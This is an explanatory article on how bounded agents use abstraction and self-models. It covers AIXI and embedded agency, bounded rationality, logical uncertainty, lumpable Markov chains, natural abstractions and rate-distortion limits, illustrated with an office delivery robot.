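# Abstraction and self-modelling in bounded agents

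## Agents smaller than the world they live in

Abstraction and self-modelling in bounded agents is a subject in decision theory, computer science and cognitive science. It concerns people, animals, robots and other agents that must act in a world far too detailed for them to represent in full. A bounded agent's memory, computing time, observations and energy are scarce relative to its task. It therefore works with abstractions, which are descriptions that drop most of the detail and keep enough to answer chosen questions. The agent is also part of the world, so some of its descriptions are about itself, and these are limited by the same scarce resources.

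A robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an agent, meaning that it takes in information and chooses what to do. Its environment is whatever it acts on and receives information from, which here includes the corridors, lifts, doors and people. An observation is the information that reaches the robot at one step, such as a camera image, and an action is something it can do at that step, such as turning left or calling the lift. Its internal state is everything it stores and runs at a given moment. Part of that state is a world-model, which the robot uses to predict what it will observe if it takes a given action. A floor plan with a note that the third-floor door locks at six would be a crude world-model.

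These definitions treat the robot and the building as separate. Much of the theory of rational choice assumes that this separation is real.

### Outside the world and inside it

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains how it works. AIXI starts with every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives each program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and discards any program that contradicts its experience. It then plans to the end of its life and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the assumptions AIXI relies on: the environment is computable, simpler environments are more probable in advance, and someone has fixed how far ahead reward counts.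 Under these assumptions, no agent does better than AIXI on average over all computable environments.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means a machine can produce a series of approximations that converges on the answer, but there is in general no way to tell from the series when it has reached it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts embedded agents with AIXI, which it illustrates with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical or computational part of the world that she models, acts in and tries to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller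 than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

Theories of rationality usually assume that an agent can hold an exact model of its environment and think through the consequences of every available action. They also assume that an agent unsure which environment it is in can hold every possible one in memory and rule out those that its observations refute. An agent larger than its environment can do all of this, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent can do none of it, at least not straightforwardly. An exact model of the office building would have to include the wear on each hinge, the intentions of everyone in the corridors, and the robot's own circuits. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent cannot hold an exact model of itself. To think through every action, the robot would have to follow each possible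 route through all the ways other people might respond to it. Holding every possible building in memory is harder still, since the robot cannot hold an exact model of even one.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be useful without being runnable. They object that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than its world, and so leaves out problems that differ in kind from the ones it solves. AIXI could be defended as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane in physics, that real agents need only approximate. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These results do not answer the objection, because the program that played Pac-Man was outside its game, as Alexei is outside his.

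### Bits, entropy and mutual information

We can measure how much smaller an agent is than its world in bits, a unit from information theory. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling eight parcel lockers apart takes three bits, because three such questions separate 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. Likewise, a memory of n bits can distinguish at most 2^n situations.

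Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, even when the possibilities are not equally likely. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Suppose the recipient of a parcel is at desk A half of the time, at desk B a quarter of the time, and at desks C and D an eighth of the time each. The entropy of her location is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If all four desks were equally likely, it would be 2 bits. A robot can use this difference by asking about A first, then B, then C, which takes 1.75 questions on average.

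Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a fire door is open half of the time, and the robot's camera reports its state correctly nine times in ten, whether it is open or closed. The robot's uncertainty about the door falls from one bit to about 0.47 bits after the report, so the camera provides about 0.53 bits of information. A camera that was right only half of the time in either state would provide no information about the door, however many images it took.

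### Four different shortages

Herbert Simon brought limits of this sort into the theory of choice. Mid-twentieth-century economists reasoned about an "economic man" who knows his options, has stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits Simon with introducing the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. Simon acknowledged that he had little evidence. He saw no sign that people carry out the classical calculations in choices of any complexity, but he based his alternative procedures on common experience because psychology did not yet offer the evidence he needed.

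Memory, computing time, observation and energy are separate limits, and a surplus of one often does nothing for a shortage of another.

The first limit is memory. Suppose the building has 300 doors, each open or shut. The robot can easily store one exact snapshot of the doors, which takes 300 bits. A table that assigns a probability to every possible snapshot has 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to store even with a faster processor or a better camera. The robot would need only 300 numbers if it treated the doors as independent of one another, but then it could not represent a building in which an alarm shuts all of them at once.

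An agent can run short of computing time even when nothing is hidden and the rules take up almost no memory. A chess player sees the whole board and knows what every move does, but Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He proposed looking for clearly won positions, picking a move that might lead to one, and checking only the opponent's replies to that move. In the two positions he tried, this left fewer than 100 variations to examine. He noted that the saving depends on the game, since the method works when a fair share of won positions can be recognised as won.

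Limits of observation, by contrast, can't be overcome by more calculation. If the recipient's office door is closed, the robot can't calculate whether she is inside. It has to knock, wait, or ask someone. Simon added that gathering information usually uses resources, so an agent must also decide how much to gather before it acts.

Energy has received much less attention in this literature. Hutter remarks in passing that a robot with AIXI for a brain would at first need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. That robot would fail from ignorance, since Hutter's formula does not count the energy it uses to think. A delivery robot runs its camera, processor and wheels on one battery. With a quarter of the charge left, it may have enough memory, time and information to work out the best route, but too little energy to both work it out and drive it.

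### Knowing the laws without knowing what follows

The chess player's problem also arises outside chess. An agent can be smaller than its world and still have a correct description of it, because a short set of laws can generate a very long history. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

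*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is ordinary uncertainty, and only an observation can resolve it. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she has not calculated it. This is logical uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking alone.

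Standard probability theory does not allow for the second kind of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

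Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices count as reasonable if no trading strategy that can be generated in polynomial time (a common standard for feasible computation) can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a finite sum. An algorithm that meets this condition learns to assign about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, as long as there is no efficient way to predict such digits. A computable agent can thus hold orderly beliefs about results it has not yet calculated. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The researchers call the algorithm impractical, and an agent with only seconds to decide could not get a usable probability from it.

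### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian learning starts from a set of hypotheses with a prior probability for each. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the set and has a prior probability above zero. In game theory, this property is called a "grain of truth". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate the classic result that if the assumption holds, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities along the course of action it actually follows, even in a world that keeps changing.

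An agent may never settle on one hypothesis if all the hypotheses it considers are false. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses about a door, that it is open on 70 per cent of mornings or on 30 per cent, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact the door is open on half of all mornings, at random. Each open morning multiplies the odds in favour of "70 per cent" by 7/3, and each shut morning divides them by 7/3. When open mornings are ten ahead, the robot favours "70 per cent" by about 4,800 to 1. But the lead of open over shut mornings is a random walk, so shut mornings will eventually be ten ahead, and the robot will then be just as confident in "30 per cent". It will keep swinging between the two for as long as it runs.

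The robot still has one guarantee about its predictions. If we score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, so that lower totals are better, the robot's total can exceed that of either hypothesis by at most log₂(1/prior), which here is one bit. This is only partly reassuring, because both hypotheses are themselves wrong. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and the agent may misidentify what causes what. They also note that existing results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

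AIXI's hypothesis set includes every computable world. An embedded agent's set is far smaller, and its world contains other agents that are modelling it. Meulemans and colleagues show why one cannot simply add the missing hypotheses. Suppose two agents each hold a set of possible strategies for the other, and the first agent's actual strategy is missing from the second agent's set. Adding it changes what the second agent expects and therefore what it does, and its new strategy may now be missing from the first agent's set. The agents need sets rich enough from the start to contain the agents that reason with them. Such sets exist for idealised agents, through constructions such as reflective oracles, but those agents have computing power that no bounded agent has.

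The delivery robot faces a version of this even in an empty building, because the world it has to model includes itself. Whether the parcel arrives by noon depends as much on the robot's battery, how long it deliberates at each junction and which route it chooses as on the doors and the lift. Simon saw that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", since an organism has to take its own speed and computing capacity as given when it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues build this into the agent's model, so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. A bounded agent would have to make those predictions with the same memory and time that it needs for the doors and the lift.

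## What an abstraction is

Most ways of simplifying a delivery robot's model of an office building would make it useless, such as keeping the colour of every door but not which doors are locked. In the essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information about a system while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of it reliably. He argues that most problems of embedded agents reduce to abstraction, because an agent smaller than its world has to leave most of the world out of its model.

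One of his examples is a box of gas. A physicist who keeps only a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy, can predict the pressure very precisely without following any of the huge number of individual particles. Another is a NAND gate, a chip component whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer builds it from transistors and wires, then ignores them and reasons only about inputs and outputs, counting readings of 0.01 and 0.02 volts both as a logical zero. Noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, so predictions from this abstraction are reliable but not perfect. Wentworth also gives the example of a street map of New York. It leaves out potholes, water mains and building fronts, but one can still use it to find distances and which places are reachable from where.

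A query is a question about a system that someone uses an abstraction to answer. The street map works well for queries about routes, but a construction crew deciding where to dig also needs a map of the water mains. Which map is better depends on its use. Wentworth therefore takes the queries as given and states the map-maker's problem as discarding as much information as possible while still being able to answer them accurately. Without a list of queries, the problem has no sensible solution, because nothing determines how much detail to keep, from a blank sheet to a full-size replica of the city.

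### From detailed states to abstract states

Let S be the set of detailed states a system can be in. An abstraction is a function φ that assigns an abstract state φ(s) to each s in S. It groups together the detailed states that share an abstract state. If a group contains more than one detailed state, φ discards information, because an agent that stores only φ(s) cannot tell those states apart.

A query is also a function of the detailed state, and it can be answered exactly from φ if the answer is the same for every state within each group. If the robot records only which floor someone is on, it can tell whether she is upstairs but not whether she is sitting by a window. When the answer varies within a group, the robot has to guess. Distortion is the expected error or loss from relying on the abstraction instead of the full state, and rate-distortion theory studies how many bits it takes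 to keep distortion below a given level.

An abstraction must at least answer one query. An agent that acts on its abstraction also needs it to preserve the values of actions, so that the agent still chooses well. An agent that plans many steps ahead also benefits from an abstraction whose current state predicts its next one, since otherwise the agent may have to go back to the details at every step.

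### Keeping the values of actions

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from experience how to collect reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. If the hallway is a grid 10 squares wide and 50 long, the agent can be in 500 positions. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect its best action or the reward it can expect, so it can ignore that position and keep only 50 abstract states.

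Abel measures how bad a grouping is by its value loss. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. V\*(s) is the value of s to an agent that sees every detail and acts as well as possible, and V^φ(s) is the value of s to an agent that sees only abstract states and follows the best policy available to it. The value loss is the average of V\*(s) − V^φ(s) over the states in which the agent might start. By this measure, an agent can safely group two states that look nothing alike, provided it loses no reward by doing so.

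Abel draws on Li and colleagues' ranking of state groupings from strict to loose. Under the strictest rule, two states may share a group only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. This is a form of bisimulation, the computer science term for states that behave alike step by step. Looser rules require only that each action has the same value in both states, or only that the best action and its value are the same. Li and colleagues proved that an agent can plan with any of these groupings and still behave optimally.

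The guarantee fails under the loosest rule, which requires only that grouped states share the same best action. Suppose a robot can reach the parcel room by a short corridor or a long one, and the best action in both is "go straight on". If the robot groups the corridors together, it still knows what to do in either. But at the junction before them, both turnings lead to the same state in its model, so it has no reason to choose the short one.

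Abel also gives a bound for groupings that are roughly right. If the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε between states in the same group, the value loss is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward for one step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent can collect at most 10 in total. A tolerance of ε = 0.001 then limits the loss to 0.2, but with ε = 0.05 the bound is 10, the same as that maximum, so it guarantees nothing. Finding a good grouping can also take a lot of computation. Abel cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compressed one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a feasible time.

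### Abstractions that predict their own next state

An abstraction is closed if its present state predicts its next state as well as the full detail would. The simplest setting for this is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. If we group the states, the resulting process may or may not be a Markov chain. This is the question of lumpability, and *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) credits Kemeny and Snell with the early work on it. The grouping is closed, whatever the starting state, if within every group all the states have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

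Suppose the recipient of a parcel moves among four desks, and her desk in the next hour depends only on her desk now. Desks A and B are on the second floor, and C and D are on the third. The robot needs to know only which floor she is on. In one building, a lift makes changing floors equally easy from every desk. In another, the only way to change floors is a staircase between B and C.

| Desk now | Lift: chance of A, B, C, D next | Lift: chance of changing floor | Stairs: chance of A, B, C, D next | Stairs: chance of changing floor |
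|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2, 0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 |

In the building with the lift, she changes floor with probability 0.2 from every desk, even though the desks differ in other ways, so the grouping into floors is exactly closed. A two-state model, in which she stays on her floor with probability 0.8 and changes with probability 0.2, gives correct forecasts for any number of hours ahead. For example, the chance that she will be on the other floor in two hours is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

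In the building with the stairs, she spends a quarter of her time at each desk in the long run, so she still changes floor in one hour out of five. A robot that counted her floor changes would arrive at the same two-state model. This time its forecast of 0.2 is off by 0.2 at every desk, because the true chance of a change is either 0 or 0.4. The errors don't average out over longer forecasts either. If the robot knows only her present floor, the model still gives a 0.32 chance that she will be on the other floor in two hours, but the true chance is 0.24. It is lower because she is at the desk beside the stairs just after changing floor, and so is more likely than usual to go straight back.

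We can also express the loss in bits. In the lift building, the uncertainty about her next floor is about 0.72 bits whether the robot knows her floor or her exact desk. In the stairs building, it is 0.72 bits if the robot knows only her floor and about 0.49 if it knows her desk, so ignoring the desk adds nearly a quarter of a bit of uncertainty every hour. The lift building has closure even though her next floor is uncertain, so closure is different from predictability, which *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) defines as the existence of a rule that guesses the next group without error.

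The stairs building does have a closed two-state abstraction, but it answers a different query. If we group B and C as "beside the stairs" and A and D as "away from the stairs", the chance of moving from one group to the other is 0.4 at every desk. The current group is therefore enough to give the probabilities of the next group, but the robot can't use it to decide which floor to go to. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* mentions the extreme case of putting every state into a single group. We can then correctly forecast that the system will stay in that group, but we learn nothing about the system. An agent therefore has to check both that an abstraction is closed and that it answers the agent's queries.

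Useful groupings with exact closure may be hard to find or may not exist. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) reports on a search method that found exact groupings for some chains but none for a gene model. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) discusses weak lumpability, in which a grouping is closed only for certain starting probabilities. When a grouping is not exactly closed, researchers can measure the error. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) does this by expanding the grouped chain back to the original states and comparing its transition probabilities with those of the original chain.

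Some of the most successful abstractions come from physics. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of particles, where only the internal energy fluctuates. They calculate that specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the exact state of the particles takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits. Of the 33.3 bits, 28.9 carry information about the future energy in steps of a millisecond. Only half of the bits in the exact state carry information about its future, even in steps of a nanosecond. The energy description is smaller by a factor of more than 10^19, and a larger share of its information helps predict its own future.

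### Causal states

An agent whose abstraction isn't closed can sometimes repair it by remembering the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study how much it has to remember. They put two histories of observations, h and h′, in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for all future observations, that is, if P(future | h) = P(future | h′). They prove that the causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts future observations as well as the whole history does.

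Suppose that in the stairs building the robot sees only which floor the recipient is on. The causal state is then her present floor and the number of hours since she last changed floor. Just after a change, she has a 40 per cent chance of changing again in the next hour. If she stays, the chance drops to 13 per cent, then rises to just over 15 per cent. After that it hardly changes, but it never settles completely, so perfect prediction from floors alone would need infinitely many causal states. A robot that recorded the time since her last change only as "just arrived", "one hour" or "longer" would predict almost as well.

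It would still predict less well than a robot that knew her desk. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, separate these cases by comparing how much the abstract history and the detailed history each reveal about the abstract future. An abstraction has informational closure when the detailed history adds nothing. They also define causal closure, which holds when setting some abstract variables is enough to guarantee what happens to others. In their example, a computer program runs the command c = a + b. The result depends on the values of a and b, and the electrons in the transistors make no further difference. According to *Emergence* (2025), Rosas and colleagues showed that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

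An agent should be careful about using this equivalence to choose actions. Rosas and colleagues warn that causal states support conclusions about interventions only if the agent observes the whole system, or if the probabilities it has learned stay the same when someone intervenes. For example, a robot might learn that a red light beside a door reliably predicts that the door is locked, but unscrewing the bulb would not unlock the door.

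### Noise, ignorance, compression and rough calculation

Noise also destroys information, but what it destroys doesn't depend on any query. An engineer who treats 0.01 and 0.02 volts as the same logical zero drops a difference that the gate's users don't need, while a stray voltage that flips the output destroys the value they wanted to know.

An abstraction determines which states an agent distinguishes, while ignorance is a lack of information about which state the world is in. An agent can have either without the other. For example, the robot may represent the recipient's location only by floor and be certain that she is on the third, or it may represent all four desks separately and not know which one she is at.

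Lossless compression saves space without discarding anything. The robot could use short codes for desks where it often finds the recipient and longer codes for the others, and still recover the exact desk every time. Shalizi and Crutchfield contrast their approach with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random sequences, because the program has to reproduce every digit. A model that only has to predict coin tosses can be tiny, since the best forecast is "heads half of the time". Shalizi and Crutchfield credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett with basing his account of patterns on a related trade-off, where a large gain in simplicity can justify a small loss of accuracy.

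Approximate calculation keeps the full description but does less work to draw conclusions from it. A robot with the full four-desk table that is short of time might round its figures or stop after a few steps. It would still distinguish every desk, but its forecasts would be slightly off. By contrast, the two-state model of the lift building leaves out the desks and gives exact forecasts of her floor. Bounded agents often abstract and approximate at once, and it helps to know which caused an error, because more computing time will correct a rounded calculation but won't add a desk that the model left out.

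### Would different agents find the same abstractions?

If abstractions depend on queries, agents with different interests might share few of them. Wentworth expects a good deal of overlap, and explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world, that humans mostly use these abstractions too, and that the abstractions mostly consist of information that stays relevant at a distance.

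The third part is the reason for the first. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon washes out the effects of each hair moving on the cat, so the mouse could not use those movements even if it could see them. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, and nearly any animal in the mouse's place would need to track them. According to Wentworth's more general telephone theorem, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, information remains relevant arbitrarily far away only if it is conserved almost perfectly along the way.

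In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden quantity. Once an agent knows the value of its quantity, learning X₁ must give no further information about X₂. The result is that Alice can be sure her quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever quantity Bob uses, exactly when X₁ alone determines her quantity and X₂ alone does too.

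The proof is short. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity must be a function of each. Conversely, if each observation determines Alice's quantity, then the two observations share that information, and Bob's quantity must contain everything they share. Temperature meets the condition for well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. We can learn the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the details of one portion don't help us predict the details of the other.

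This supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to. Bob could store the state of every particle in one portion of the gas and never calculate its temperature, even though what he stores would determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that such a quantity does not always exist, and that the interesting cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the observations and how to divide them up.

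Agents with different senses may disagree about that. Shalizi and Moore describe an observer who starts with the variables it can measure and cares about, then adds distinctions until the current state is enough to predict the next one. The system's dynamics determine a unique coarsest result for any given starting variables, but not which variables to start with. In the stairs building, two agents could correctly reach different results. An agent that could sense only whether someone was beside the stairs would stop at once, because that grouping is already closed. An agent that could sense only floors would end up tracking the hours since the last change.

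Goals raise the same difficulty. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Wentworth whether a whale is a fish. Wentworth replied that whales share many properties with fish and that grouping them together is useful for studying body shape. For most of what biologists study, such as metabolism and genes, grouping whales with mammals is more useful. He sees both categories as natural clusters that overlap. This defence is reasonable, but it means that there are several good abstractions and that an agent's purposes determine which one it uses. *Natural Abstractions* accepts that usefulness depends on what an agent needs to predict, but argues that most agents need to predict similar things.

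The evidence on whether different agents form the same abstractions is mixed. Babies learn a word from one or two examples, which Wentworth takes as a sign that they already share most of their concepts with adults. But humans have similar brains and similar needs, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other kinds of minds. *Natural Abstractions* reports that artificial neural networks trained to recognise images often develop similar internal features. It also cites Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task. Wentworth acknowledges that his theory does not yet cover mathematical concepts and that his theorems do not yet specify which agents will converge.

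The hypothesis is most plausible for agents that observe the same things and face similar problems. Two delivery robots in the stairs building would probably both learn to track floors. A fire marshal who wanted to know how quickly people could leave would do better to track who was sitting beside the stairs.

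## Why limited capacity forces abstraction

The definition of an abstraction does not require an agent to use one. A robot with enough memory could record every door, desk and person in its building without grouping any states together. A counting argument with three premises shows why a bounded agent may not have this option.

The argument assumes that an agent has n bits of memory, including whatever it is currently observing, and that the world influences its choices only through this memory. The memory can be in at most 2^n different states. The argument also assumes that the world can be in more than 2^n states, and that the agent loses something by treating any two of them alike. Because there are more of these world states than memory states, at least two of them must leave the agent in the same memory state. The agent will then behave identically in both and lose something as a result.

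A small shortage of memory can make an agent treat many different states as the same. If the robot has 290 bits, ten fewer than it needs for an exact snapshot of its building's 300 doors, each of its memory states corresponds to 2^10 = 1,024 different snapshots on average. Whether this matters depends on the task, because the second premise concerns only differences that affect the agent's performance. If the robot's route passes ten doors, ten bits are enough to record the state of those doors.

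The argument shows that the agent must merge states, but a robot could do that by forgetting ten doors at random. To conclude that a useful agent has to abstract, we also need the premise that some ways of merging states reduce an agent's reward more than others. Abel tested this with simulated agents learning to find a goal in a grid divided into four rooms. In one version, the squares had colours that had no effect, and agents whose abstractions ignored irrelevant differences collected more reward. In another version, without colours, a hand-made abstraction that kept only which room the agent was in reduced about 200 states to four and ruined learning.

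### The least error a given memory allows

The counting argument doesn't show how large the loss will be. Merging two states costs little if one of them almost never occurs, or if confusing them does little harm. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, takes both into account. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, use it to describe agents with limited capacity. Its central quantity is the rate-distortion function:

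R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all p(z|x) for which E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D

Here X is the state of the world and Z is the agent's representation of it. The encoding rule p(z|x) gives the probability that the agent represents state x as z. The distortion d(x,z) is the loss from relying on z when the true state is x, E[d(X,Z)] is the average loss, and D is the largest average loss the agent will accept. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the world and the representation. R(D) is therefore the smallest number of bits about the world that an agent can keep while holding its average loss at or below D.

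The inverse of this function, the distortion-rate function D(R), gives the smallest average loss possible with R bits. A memory of n bits can't carry more than n bits of information about anything, so no agent with such a memory can have an average loss below D(n).

Suppose a larger building has 1,000 doors, each open or shut with equal probability and independently of the others. The robot must state the position of every door, and its distortion is the fraction it gets wrong. In this case the rate for each door is

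R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

for any D between 0 and ½. The function h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability D. The formula has a simple explanation. The robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about a door. If its record is wrong with probability D, it is still uncertain whether the record is right, and that uncertainty is h(D). The record has supplied the difference.

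A memory of 500 bits holds half a bit per door, so the lowest possible error D satisfies 1 − h(D) = 0.5, which gives D ≈ 0.11. The table compares this limit with the error of the simplest strategy, in which the robot stores as many doors as will fit and guesses the rest.

| Memory in bits | Lowest possible error | Error if the robot stores doors one by one and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
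| 100 | 32% | 45% |
| 250 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 500 | 11% | 25% |
| 750 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The robot can therefore use 100 bits better by summarising groups of doors than by listing 100 individual doors. Suppose it divides the doors into 100 groups of ten and uses one bit per group to record whether most of the doors in it are open. If it then assumes that every door matches its group's majority, it gets about 38 per cent wrong. It doesn't know the state of any door for certain, but it makes about 70 fewer mistakes than a robot that knows 100 doors perfectly and nothing about the other 900.

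The first bits also reduce error the most. With the best encoding, the first 100 bits reduce the expected number of wrong doors from 500 to about 316, while the last 100 reduce it by only about 13. This pattern is general because R(D) is always convex, which means that each further reduction in error of the same size takes at least as many bits as the one before.

Approaching the 32 per cent limit takes more than clever grouping. One method is to generate 2^100 reference patterns of open and shut doors at random and store only the number of the closest match. But the list of patterns would take up far more space than the building's 1,000 bits, and searching it would take far longer than any delivery. Rate-distortion theory counts only the bits that vary with the world, leaving out the storage and computation needed to encode and decode them. The limit is therefore a true lower bound on error,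 but a bounded agent may not be able to approach it.

If the robot's task concerns only 100 particular doors and it knows which ones in advance, it can store those doors exactly and make no errors. If someone instead chooses the doors at random after the robot has filled its memory, its expected error is again at least 32 per cent. The memory and the building are the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes from knowing the doors in advance.

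Whoever applies the theory has to choose the queries by choosing the distortion d, and Abel points out that a badly chosen d can miss what matters. For example, inverting the brightness of every pixel in a photograph produces a large error on most pixel-by-pixel measures, although a viewer can still recognise the scene. A related method, the information bottleneck, replaces d with a quantity Y that the agent wants to predict. It minimises the number of bits the representation keeps about X for a given amount of information about Y. Y is often easier to specify than d, but someone still has to choose it.

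### Learning with a limited capacity

An agent that learns by reward has a natural measure of distortion, which is the reward it loses. Abel uses it in a problem where a learner watches an expert. He asks how many abstract states the learner needs in order to act almost as well, and he looks for the abstraction that minimises

number of abstract states + β × average value lost compared with the expert.

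The number β sets how heavily lost value counts. When β is near zero, the learner merges almost all states, and as β grows, it keeps more of them distinct. This sum is hard to minimise directly, so his algorithm minimises a related one built from the entropy of the abstract states and the difference between the learner's choices and the expert's.

Abel also found that an abstraction can be good enough to act on but too coarse to learn with. He describes three states in a row, with a small reward for waiting in either of the first two and a large one for waiting in the third. The first two have nearly equal action values, so an agent that already knows what to do loses little reward by merging them. An agent that still has to learn can fail if it merges them and cycles through "left", "right" and "wait" in each state it distinguishes. It steps left, steps right, waits, then steps left again,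 so it never reaches the third state. It concludes that the third state is unreachable and settles for the small reward. If it kept separate records for the first two states, it could have tried "right" in the second and reached the third.

Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, put the limit in a different place. Their agent holds exact probabilities for every environment it might be in, but only a limited amount of that information can influence its actions. It chooses a rule that maximises

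expected reward − λ × I(environment; action),

where λ is the price of using information. In one simulation the agent chose among three slot machines, whose average payouts it believed to be around −1, 0 and 1, with considerable uncertainty about each. When information was cheap, the agent played each machine as often as it thought that machine likely to be the best, which is a good way to explore. As the price rose it gave up the worst machine, then the middle one, and played only the most promising.

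When the penalty on information, λ, was very large, the agent's choices became random. Arumugam and colleagues interpret this to mean that the penalty outweighed the benefit of even exploiting information. But random play can't be the best response to the stated objective. Always playing the third machine has a higher expected payout and, because the action never changes, also uses no information about which environment the agent is in. The choices were probably random because the algorithm starts from random choice and improves it over a fixed number of rounds, which are too few when λ is large.

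The same framework gives a guarantee for an agent that can acquire at most R units of information. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected total shortfall over T rounds, compared with always taking the best of K actions, is at most

√(½KTR) + T√D(R).

The first term is the loss from learning, which rises with the amount the agent tries to learn. The second is the loss from settling for less than the best action, where D(R) is the smallest average squared shortfall possible with R units of information. Since the first term grows only with the square root of T, the bound is lower with modest aims when the agent has little time and with more ambitious ones when it has a lot. In simulations with ten machines, agents with some penalty on information found the best machine with less loss than agents with none, but agents with too high a penalty kept losing at a steady rate.

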